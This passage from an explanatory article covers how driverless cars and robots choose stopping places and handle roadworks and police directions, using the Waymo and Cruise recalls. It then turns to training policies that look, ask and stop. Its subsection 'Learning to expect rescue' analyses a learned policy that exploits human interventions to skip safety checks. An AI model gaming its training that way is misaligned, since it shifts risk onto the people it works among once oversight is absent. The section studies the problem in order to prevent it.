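The new UN regulation uses the more modest term *mitigated risk condition*, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026). Two months before the regulation was adopted, SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that the text did not define an unsafe stopping place or require companies to report stopping in one.

### Five ways to end or shorten a trip

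The options below run roughly from the one that needs the most perception to the one that needs the least.

| Option | What the car must perceive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue more slowly | Everything it needs for normal driving, but at shorter range | Faster traffic catches up, or the fault gets worse |
| Leave at the next exit | Lanes, traffic and the exit, perhaps for several minutes | The car drives further with a fault |
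| Pull over | The road edge, a free space, and anyone beside or behind the car | It hits somebody on the way, or blocks a ramp or cycle lane |
| Stop in lane | Its lane ahead and the traffic behind | Another vehicle runs into it |
| Brake hard | Little beyond the reason for braking | The driver behind cannot stop in time |

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) treats a straight stop and an in-lane stop as the two simplest manoeuvres. A car can make a straight stop without detecting the lane markings, but on a bend it will leave its lane. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) uses full braking as the last fallback because it is simple to calculate and consistently reduces the risk of a collision.

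Where and how quickly a vehicle should stop depends on the fault and the road. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and slow gently to a stop, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider what a remote operator should do after the car has stopped. A car stopped in a motorway lane usually needs to move, but a faulty one may swerve into the next lane or lose its connection halfway. Moving is less urgent on a city street, where the difference in speed between the stopped car and other traffic is smaller. Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk, and Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where its fallback would leave it with only those two options. A car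 that can only stop in its lane might then have to avoid motorway tunnels without a shoulder.

#### Pulling over without a view of the kerb

A car has to see the kerb to pull over, but it may need to pull over because it can no longer see. A remote operator may not be able to help, since the operator relies mainly on the same sensors. Kröger and Brettin recommend backup systems of different designs, so that a single cause is less likely to disable them all.

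The car can also use what its sensors recorded before they failed. Suppose it is travelling at 90 km/h when its forward sensors fail, and the last image showed 100 metres of clear shoulder. If it takes half a second to react, it can stop within that distance by braking at about 3.6 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. However, the image will be 7.5 seconds old by the time the car stops, and somebody could have stepped out of a broken-down van in that time. The car also needs a working sensor at the side or rear to check for traffic as it moves over.

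It is safer still to prepare the stop before a failure. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) covers the planning for a system that adapts an emergency stop to the current situation while everything still works. After a failure, the car can then carry out the stop without any electrical or electronic system.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, but slowed down and drove in. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) says the incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, and reports no injuries.

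Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation. According to the report, on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The defect is therefore in the car's response to flooding it has already detected.

The filing leaves the cause field blank. It also omits the depth of the water, how far away the car detected it, how fast the car entered it, and whether anyone was following. It does not mention a request to remote assistance. Since the defect applies only to faster roads, the software may have been avoiding a stop where another vehicle could hit the car from behind. This explanation is a guess, but the danger of being hit from behind is real and worth calculating.

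Suppose the car is travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) and takes half a second to react to the water. The driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds after the car does and can brake at 6 m/s², a hard stop on a wet road.

| How the car brakes | Distance it needs | Driver two seconds behind | Driver one second behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently, at 3 m/s² | 62 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Hard, at 6 m/s² | 36 m | Stops in time | Hits the car at a closing speed of 32 km/h |

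If the car detects the water at least 62 metres away, it can stop gently. Between 36 and 62 metres, stopping is riskier if somebody is close behind, which the car can check with its rear sensors. Below 36 metres, the car will reach the water whatever it does, but braking still reduces its speed and may keep it out of the deepest part.

Slowing to a crawl instead of stopping avoids little of the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose the car has slowed to 10 mph. It can stop gently in just over 3 metres, and the driver behind has had to slow down too. Anyone who arrives later at 40 mph would approach the car at a relative speed of 40 mph if it had stopped, and 30 mph if it were still crawling. A stationary car with its hazard lights on also warns them about the flood.

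Whether to stop depends on the probability that the water is impassable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping causes a serious crash from behind one time in 1,000, and driving into impassable water causes an equally serious accident one time in 20. Stopping is then safer if the chance that the water is impassable is above 2 percent. If a vehicle following closely raises the risk of a crash to one in 50, the threshold rises to 40 percent. The case for stopping is weaker when the car is empty, because the water would mainly damage the car, while a crash from behind could injure people. But the same software also drove cars with passengers, and a car that has stopped short of the water can still turn round.

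As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where its cars drive when flooding is likely. This makes the cars less likely to encounter deep water, but the filing doesn't describe any change to what they do if they encounter it. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development in May.

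Flooding caused trouble again on 18 November 2026, when several Waymo cars got stuck on San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

Bad weather can make many cars look for a stopping place at once. During a 2024 storm in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including in a ramp area (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, *When Stopping Fails*, 2026). Software faults can also stop many cars at once. The Next Web reports that a malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stationary in traffic in Wuhan. A shoulder with room for one car may not have room for ten, so a fleet operator needs to allocate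 stopping places as well as find them.

### The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

A car can also cause harm by leaving a place where it should have stayed. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

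According to Koopman's timeline, the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated the slip as a fault and stopped the car. She survived with severe injuries.

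According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to make the car pull over after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who was involved. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Moving out of traffic would have been reasonable if it had really been a side impact.

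The car had evidence against that conclusion. It had last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and it had not detected her moving clear. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. A system that kept track of people after losing sight of them would have assigned a high probability to her being under the car or right beside it.

If dragging a person is 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane for half a minute, the car should have moved only if the chance that somebody was underneath it was below about one in 1,000. Its sensors had a poor view of the space beneath it, so it could hardly have established this alone. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The remote staff who connected had video and sound of the impact, and could have told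 the car to stay where it was.

Existing rules on restarting may not cover a case like the Cruise car's. Kröger and Brettin explain that European rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. But the Cruise car's first stop was only emergency braking, and the car was still on its way to its minimal risk condition. The same requirement should apply to any stop after an impact.

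Cruise's software update would have kept the car still in this situation. The company estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would cover that distance in 2.5 to 25 weeks.

### Arms, legged robots and drones

A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually freeze safely, but how it freezes matters. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop:

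- *Category 0* cuts power to the motors immediately.
- *Category 1* brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- *Category 2* brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

If an arm holds a glass panel with electrically powered suction, cutting all power may drop the panel on somebody, so the gripper needs its own power supply or a valve that keeps the vacuum. If the arm has pinned a person's hand against the bench, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), therefore requires a way to move the joints without motor power. The standard also covers the *protective stop*, which halts the robot to protect people but lets it resume its program.

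A two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. If a 1.7-metre robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. The robot should keep its balance until it can kneel or sit, and only then cut the power. This resembles a category 1 stop, but it depends on working balance sensors and enough clear floor. On a staircase, the robot may have to keep walking to the next landing. By 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their stability.

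A drone can hover while it looks or asks, but only until its battery runs low. Suppose it has six minutes of power left, and needs two minutes to return to the last place where it saw clear ground and one minute to land there. It can spend at most three minutes looking for somewhere closer, and less if the search takes it further from that clear ground. As with pulling over, the drone may have to land because the downward camera it would use for landing has failed, so it should record possible landing places while the camera works. Cutting the motors is the last resort, since a drone that falls from 30 metres can hit the ground at nearly 90 km/h.

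### Checklist for a stopping place

Designers can use these questions to compare possible stopping places. An unfavourable answer doesn't rule a place out if every alternative is worse.

1. Can the machine see the whole space and the way there? If it is relying on memory, could somebody have moved in since?
2. Can the driver behind stop if the car brakes as planned?
3. Will later traffic see the stopped car in time? At 40 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 53 metres on a wet road.
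4. Could anyone be under the machine, trapped against it or dependent on it to hold a load? If it can't tell, it should hold still and ask, provided that holding still doesn't keep up the pressure on them.
5. Does the place block a ramp, a crossing, a tram line or an emergency route?
6. Will the place become more dangerous while the machine waits, for example because water is rising?
7. What happens if the power or the connection fails after the stop?
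8. Is there enough room if other machines stop for the same reason?
9. Who must confirm that the machine can move again, and what can that person see?

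## Handling roadworks, police directions and other scenes where normal rules are suspended

Roadworks and crash scenes can be as ambiguous to a car as the police officer standing in a junction with one arm raised. A row of cones may close the car's own lane or the one beside it. A patrol car that weaves across a Californian freeway with its lights on is probably holding traffic back, but drivers get no sign or signal to confirm this.

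The patrol car's manoeuvre is a *traffic break*. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police use it to give crews time to remove debris or clear a crash ahead. Hogan knew nothing about traffic breaks before encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the officer. A car's software doesn't need to identify the manoeuvre either, because it can follow a general rule to stay behind any police vehicle moving across the lanes with its lights on.

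### Combining the cues

A car can use Bayes' rule to combine several weak cues about whether a lane is closed. The arithmetic is easiest with *odds*, here the probability that the lane is closed divided by the probability that it is open. Each cue multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the cue appears when the lane is closed than when it is open.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 stretches of freeway lane is closed at night. Cones line the edge of 90 percent of closed stretches and 0.9 percent of open ones, so their likelihood ratio is 100. Seeing them raises the odds of a closure from about 1:1,000 to about 1:10, a probability of 9 percent. If the car has also passed a lane-closure sign with a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability rises to 67 percent.

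That figure is too high if the crew may have closed the next lane instead, because a closure there would also explain the cones and the sign. The car should then look for evidence that distinguishes the two cases, such as a line of cones that slants across its own lane.

Advance notice of a closure changes the car's starting estimate of whether the road is closed. If the highway agency has listed a closure and half of all listed closures are in force when the car arrives, cones are enough to raise the probability of a closure to 99 percent. The lack of a notice should lower the estimate much less than a notice raises it. If agencies list 80 percent of closures in advance, an unlisted stretch still has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being closed, and cones raise that to about 2 percent.

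Even a 2 percent chance of a closure can be enough to act on. Suppose that driving into a closed lane at full speed is 200 times as bad as slowing down and moving over when the lane is open. By the threshold formula used for the puddle, the car should slow down and move over if the probability of a closure is above 0.5 percent. Stopping in a live freeway lane might be 50 times as bad as moving over unnecessarily, because somebody could hit the car from behind, so stopping is worthwhile only if the probability of a closure is above 20 percent. A car that sees only cones should therefore slow down and change lanes, but not stop.

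### Ranking cues that conflict

Traffic law settles many conflicts by rank. An officer's directions normally override a traffic light, and temporary signs normally override permanent ones. A designer could start with this order:

| Cue | What it normally overrides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from police or authorised traffic controllers | Everything below | The gesture may be for somebody else |
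| Cones, barriers and temporary signs | Permanent signs, lane markings and the map | A crew may have left them behind, or a vehicle may have knocked them out of line |
| Traffic lights and permanent signs | Lane markings and the map | The lights may be dark |
| Advance notice of a closure | The map | Work may start late or in another place |
| Other drivers' movements | Nothing | The drivers may be wrong, or may have permission to enter |

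Ranking the cues is not enough if the car may have misread the higher-ranked one. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Suppose wrongly going is 50 times worse than wrongly waiting. The car should then go only if it is at least 98 percent sure that the wave is genuine and meant for it. By the same arithmetic, it should stop if there is a 2 percent chance that somebody is telling it to stop.

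The car needs less certainty to go if an ambulance is stuck behind it and an officer seems to be waving it forward. If going by mistake is now only twice as bad as waiting by mistake, the car should go once it is 67 percent sure that the officer wants it to, provided the way is clear.

### Why copying other drivers can mislead

Other drivers can see things that the car can't, so their movements are evidence. Suppose a lane has a 67 percent chance of being closed, and drivers enter an open lane ten times as often as a closed one. If the driver ahead enters the lane, the probability that it is closed falls to 17 percent. If a second driver independently decides to enter it too, the probability falls to 2 percent. If the second driver simply followed the first, the probability should stay at 17 percent.

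A line of cars may therefore reflect only one driver's independent decision. In Austin, several drivers illegally passed the stopped school bus before the Waymo car did. Some vehicles also have permission to enter closed lanes. A lorry carrying barriers is more likely to drive into a closed lane than an open one, so seeing it turn into a lane should raise the estimated probability that the lane is closed.

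Copying another car from the same fleet is worse still. Two cars with the same software will tend to misread the same cones, so the first car's decision gives the second almost no new information. It is safer to copy other drivers when they are being cautious than when they are being bold. If everybody else is leaving a lane or hanging back behind a patrol car, doing the same usually causes only a short delay.

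### The construction-zone recall

On freeways in 2026, Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognise closures and sometimes ranked hazards badly. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix, Arizona, and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

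On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that cars had passed flashing lights, signs and cones, and that one passenger expected to die.

The company decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

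The filing doesn't identify those other hazards, but a car could, for example, be behind a slow lorry, next to a lane that is empty because a crew has closed it. A planner that assigns a penalty of 10 to braking hard and 5 to crossing a line of cones will cross the cones rather than brake hard. The planner may even rate the closed lane as the safest place on the road, since it has no traffic. Better object detection would not correct this, because the planner already accounts for the cones.

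Raising the penalty for crossing cones to 20 would keep the car behind the lorry. The car could still cross them to avoid a serious crash, which has a penalty of 1,000. That may be right if the car can see that nobody is working there, but an absolute ban would prevent it. Waymo's school-bus software may have involved a similar conflict, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles.

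Waymo began installing the fix on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished installing it by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and respond better to emergency vehicles near them. Waymo also changed its operations to deal with planned closures and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered a construction zone.

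The car now slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. With a half-second reaction and hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph (105 km/h), 39 metres from 45 mph and 15 metres from 25 mph. Slowing down therefore protects a worker on foot even if the car never establishes whether the lane is closed. But it doesn't help when the car wrongly rules out a construction zone.

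### The November ban and recalls

The incursions continued after the remedy. Waymo later reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These probably include one on 5 November, when three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. The police were keeping the road ahead of them clear, so a planner looking for a faster way past slow traffic would have found it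 empty.

Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed freeway lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones, as Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless-car permits, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also noted that the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective action (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

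Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company still planned to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume driverless trips in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for a decision.

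On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation system. The recall for closed freeway lanes, number 26E086, had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

#### An officer who disappears from view

The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo's cars could stop for an officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

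The published accounts don't explain exactly what the software did. One plausible fault is that it treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction and returned to the junction's ordinary rules. Under Bayes' rule, that would be a mistake. If a bus passes between the car and the officer, the car will lose sight of the officer whether or not the instruction to stop still applies. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability the car assigns to the instruction still applying should not change.

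If a car loses sight of a police officer who has told it to wait, it should store the instruction with the time and the officer's last position. It should keep waiting until it sees a new gesture or has good evidence that normal traffic control has resumed. Without the second condition, it could wait forever after the officer has left. If the view clears and nobody is there, the car can watch whether traffic from each direction is following the lights again, then ask a human if it still can't tell.

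### Interference with emergency crews

Police and fire crews often have to take over a road without notice. On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. The agency had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (Shepardson, 2026, *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*).

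The agency didn't name any companies or incidents. Shepardson mentions local reports that in late May a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire engines on their way to a burning apartment building.

Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the safety engineering term for a design that is inadequate even when every part works as intended. In the letter, NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It asked companies to focus resources on the problem immediately, and planned to arrange meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Eight days after the letter, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the federal government was developing new safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

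The failures that NHTSA lists need different corrections. A car that drives into an emergency scene needs to be more cautious, but a car that blocks an ambulance may have stopped out of caution. If cars are trained to stop whenever they detect flashing lights, fewer may drive into emergency scenes but more may block the way to them. A car also needs to work out where the emergency vehicle is heading and whether there is room to move out of its way. If the car has to cross a solid line or mount a low kerb to let an ambulance past, its software must be able to rank letting the ambulance past above the ordinary traffic rule.

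### Comparing the remedies

Companies can keep cars away from such scenes by map, make them slow down on suspicion, or have them ask a human. How well each works depends on the scene:

| Scene | Excluding the place by map | Slowing down on suspicion | Asking a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned closure | Works if the notice is accurate | Helps if the crew has moved the closure | Seldom needed |
| Unannounced closure | No help | Works if the car notices a cue | Works if the car asks early enough |
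| Traffic break | No help, because it moves | Works if the car stays behind | Probably too slow |
| Officer at a junction | Helps only with planned events | Gives the car time to watch for another gesture | Useful, because the car can wait |
| Ambulance behind the car | No help | May make the delay worse | Useful only if the answer is quick |

Excluding the closed roads on the map could have prevented the Phoenix incidents, since those closures were planned. Keeping the whole fleet off freeways, as Waymo does now, also avoids unannounced freeway closures and traffic breaks. But it moves trips to city streets, where cars also meet roadworks and police officers, along with many more pedestrians. It also leaves the company without the driverless freeway experience to judge whether a remedy works.

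On a freeway, human help is useful only if the car asks for it early enough. At 65 mph, a car that sees a sign one mile before a closure has 55 seconds to get help, which is enough for a remote agent to look at the images and answer. If it first detects the closure from cones 150 metres ahead, it has only about 5 seconds, so it can't rely on human help in place of caution. Waymo's June remedy included letting remote assistance do more after a car had entered a work zone. That may get the car out sooner, but by then it has already driven among the workers.

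Slowing down on suspicion should come first in the design because it is the only one of the three that can work without a notice or a quick reply. Its record so far is poor, though. Waymo added it in June, and its cars still entered closed lanes in October and November. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the cars slowed down then. If they did, slowing down may have reduced the danger but not the number of entries.

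Waymo says in its defence that none of the incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury, and Potter reports that the company called them "largely isolated incidents". The lack of collisions is some reassurance, because a car that enters a closed lane can still detect a worker and brake. Hogan also thinks Waymo's cars avoid obstacles well enough that the traffic break would probably not have ended badly.

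But eleven incidents are too few to show that the danger is small. Even if one entry in ten led to a collision, eleven independent entries would have a 31 percent chance of producing none. Three cars with the same software at the same closure are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The people most at risk are workers who have put out cones so that they can turn their backs on traffic.

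Waymo's lower overall crash rate doesn't address the DMV's concern, because it includes many miles without closures. It would be more useful to know how many closures its cars encountered and how many they entered. Eleven entries in 100 closures would mean that the cars can't reliably handle closures, while eleven in 100,000 would mean that they nearly always do. Waymo could also report how fast each car was going when it entered and how close it came to a worker.

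## Training a policy that looks, asks and stops at the right times

Engineers can write rules such as "slow down when cones appear" by hand, but many robots and some driving systems learn how to act from data. A common method is *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy the recorded actions of a teacher, either a person or another program. This can teach a robot to close its gripper or a car to follow a bend, but it often fails to teach a machine to look, ask or stop. A teacher who already knows what the machine is unsure about has no reason to do any of these.

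### The imitation gap

Suppose a delivery robot has to learn to pass between two parked lorries. From where it stops, it can't see whether anything is blocking the gap, which is open 80 percent of the time. Its teacher is a program that runs in a simulator and has access to every object's position. The teacher goes when the gap is open and waits when it isn't, so it never edges forward to look.

The student sees the same image whether the gap is open or blocked. In 80 percent of the examples with that image the teacher went, and in 20 percent it waited. A student that copies these frequencies goes 80 percent of the time in either case. It enters a blocked gap in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of all cases and waits in front of an open gap in another 16 percent. More examples of the same kind won't reduce either figure.

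To compare policies, suppose the penalty is 100 for entering a blocked gap, 5 for waiting, and 1 for edging forward, which shows whether the gap is open.

| Policy | Enters a blocked gap | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher's frequencies | 16% | 17 |
| Always go | 20% | 20 |
| Always wait | Never | 5 |
| Edge forward, then go or wait | Never | 2 |

The student does worse than a robot that never moves. None of the demonstrations show the best policy, so the student cannot learn it by copying them.

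Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly will average the teacher's choices over all the states that look the same to it. If the student sees $o$ and the true state is $s$, its probability of taking action $a$ is

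$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\,[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \mid o]$$

One of their examples has four doors. The first opens with a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door worth 2, so the student learns to pick one of those three at random, for an average reward of about −0.67. It would do better to learn the code, but the teacher never enters it. Further training with rewards may not help much, because the student would first have to unlearn guessing and then find a long code by chance.

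### Closing the gap

The most direct remedy is to limit the teacher to what the student can sense. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) did this for a program that teaches a driving model in a simulator. The modified teacher ignored road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, braked near visible hazards, and left more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic.

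On routes of about 2 kilometres, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The amount of training data and the teacher's own score stayed the same, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to copy. On routes of about 150 metres, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Nguyen and colleagues made these changes together, so the figures don't separate the effect of hidden road users from that of the extra caution.

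A second remedy trains the teacher and student together. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) describes a version for robots that learn from images, in which the teacher loses reward when its actions differ from the student's. The same idea fits the gap between the lorries. A teacher that goes or waits at the first viewpoint would lose reward, because the student can't tell the two cases apart there. If the teacher edged forward first, the student could see what the teacher sees and copy its next step.

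When engineers can't change the teacher, they can use a method from Weihs and colleagues in which a second network learns to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. Where it predicts well, the student learns mainly by imitation, and elsewhere it learns mainly from rewards. The student can then copy the teacher's driving on the approach and learn by trial and error that edging forward increases its reward. The trial and error requires a simulator or another place where mistakes do no harm.

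Imitation can also teach a robot to look, if the demonstrations include looking. In *Behavior Cloning for Active Perception with Low-Resolution Egocentric Vision* (2026), a cheap robot arm learned by imitation alone to move its wrist camera until a partly visible plant was centred, and only then to signal a grasp. The task is simple, since the visible part of the plant shows which way to move. The result still suggests an easy precaution when collecting demonstrations, which is to have people control the robot through its own cameras instead of standing beside it with a better view.

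### Learning from human interventions

Small errors cause a separate problem for imitation. A robot that drifts slightly off course reaches places that the teacher never visited, so it has no example to follow and drifts further. *DAgger*, short for "data aggregation", addresses this in four steps:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, including where it makes mistakes.
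3. Have the teacher give the right action for the situations the policy reached.
4. Add these to the training data, train again and repeat.

DAgger doesn't close the imitation gap, because a teacher that can see between the lorries will still label 80 percent of the student's identical images as "go" and the rest as "wait".

Giving the right action for every moment also takes a lot of human time, so later versions of DAgger collect corrections only some of the time. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests help when several copies of its policy disagree. Yuan and colleagues compared both with their own method, which requests a correction only when none of the robot's possible movements would do what the user wants.

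When the robot had to insert a block into a hole, humans intervened in 5 percent of steps with the new method, 6 percent with HG-DAgger and 26 percent with EnsembleDAgger. In a simulated task, the figures were 6, 20 and 27 percent, respectively. EnsembleDAgger relies on disagreement among several policies, which is a poor trigger for intervention because some of it is harmless variation in how they would act. The HG-DAgger figures don't include the time people spent watching.

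The researchers then trained each method on the same number of recorded interventions. Their own method had the highest success rates. They kept the original policy unchanged and trained a small network to predict how the human's correction differed from what the policy would have done. When the robot later chose among possible movements, it applied the predicted correction to only half of them, so that it wouldn't forget what it could already do. They also recalibrated the robot's confidence, because training had changed how it moved.

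#### Learning to expect rescue

A policy can learn to rely on human interventions. Suppose the robot at the lorries also learns from rewards, and a human stops it 99 times in 100 when it is about to enter a blocked gap. When stopped, it waits, which has a penalty of 5. During training, the average penalty for always going is 0.2 × (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5), or about 1.2. Edging forward to look has a penalty of 2, so the robot learns to go without looking. Without the human, the average penalty for always going is 20.

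A penalty of more than about 4 for each rescue would make looking the better choice. Penalizing each rescue as heavily as the accident it prevented is safer, because the human's success rate may change. If the robot learns by imitation, engineers also have to remove the seconds before each takeover from the training data or mark them as mistakes. Otherwise the robot will learn to repeat its approach to the blocked gap. This danger follows from the arithmetic, and a company can check for it by testing the policy in a simulator where nobody intervenes.

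### Learning to look from rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy tries actions and learns which ones bring more reward. It can learn to look without demonstrations if looking increases its reward and it can remember what it saw.

Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026), in *LEAP*, trained a policy for a four-legged robot to cross simulated terrain with pits, narrow bridges and dead ends. The robot has to find the goal by sight, using one depth camera that turns and tilts. It gets no reward for looking. It earns up to 1 in total for progress towards the goal and another 1 for reaching it, and it loses 2.5 for a fall.

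Looking therefore reduces the robot's total reward only through the time it takes. If the robot walks somewhere to look and comes back, its net progress is zero. But each reward counts 1 percent less for every tenth of a second of delay, so one second spent looking reduces all later rewards by about 10 percent. Looking is worthwhile if it prevents enough falls or wrong turns to make up for that loss.

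For memory, the policy uses two maps centred on the robot, a detailed one 3.2 metres across and a coarse one 19.2 metres across. Each cell stores the estimated ground height, the uncertainty of that estimate, how often the camera has seen the cell, whether the goal appeared there, and whether the robot has been there. Observations fade with a half-life of about 1 second in the detailed map and 7 seconds in the coarse one.

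The maps also help the policy start learning to look. A policy that works directly from images adapts to one camera angle. When it first turns the camera, the unfamiliar image makes it act worse, so it learns to keep the camera still before it can discover any benefit from moving it. A pit has the same shape in the maps from every camera angle.

On new terrain, the robot reached the goal in 92.7 percent of runs with learned camera control, 74.2 percent when the camera swept back and forth on a fixed schedule, and 34.5 percent when it pointed straight ahead. Among tall pillars, which are easy to detect with a level camera, the success rate was 98.8 percent with learned control, 97.7 percent with the camera pointing straight ahead, and 75 percent with sweeping. A sweeping camera spends much of its time pointing away from the robot's path, and the information it collects there fades before the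 robot needs it.

Gökbakan and colleagues also trained a version that received the true maps. It succeeded 97.3 percent of the time but never learned to use its camera, which drifted to the edge of its range and stayed there. A policy trained to imitate this version would have had no examples of looking to learn from.

Training took 900 million simulated steps, about 20 hours on one data-centre processor. The first runs started the robot close to the goal, and later runs started it further away as it improved. Most training runs began far from the goal, so the policy learned to survey the ground first, even when the goal was near. It ran out of time in 7.7 percent of runs that started close to the goal, compared with 0.3 percent of those that started at the far end. The policy also had a 92 percent success rate in a more realistic simulation of the robot's whole body, but it has not yet been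 tested on a physical robot.

#### Paying for information

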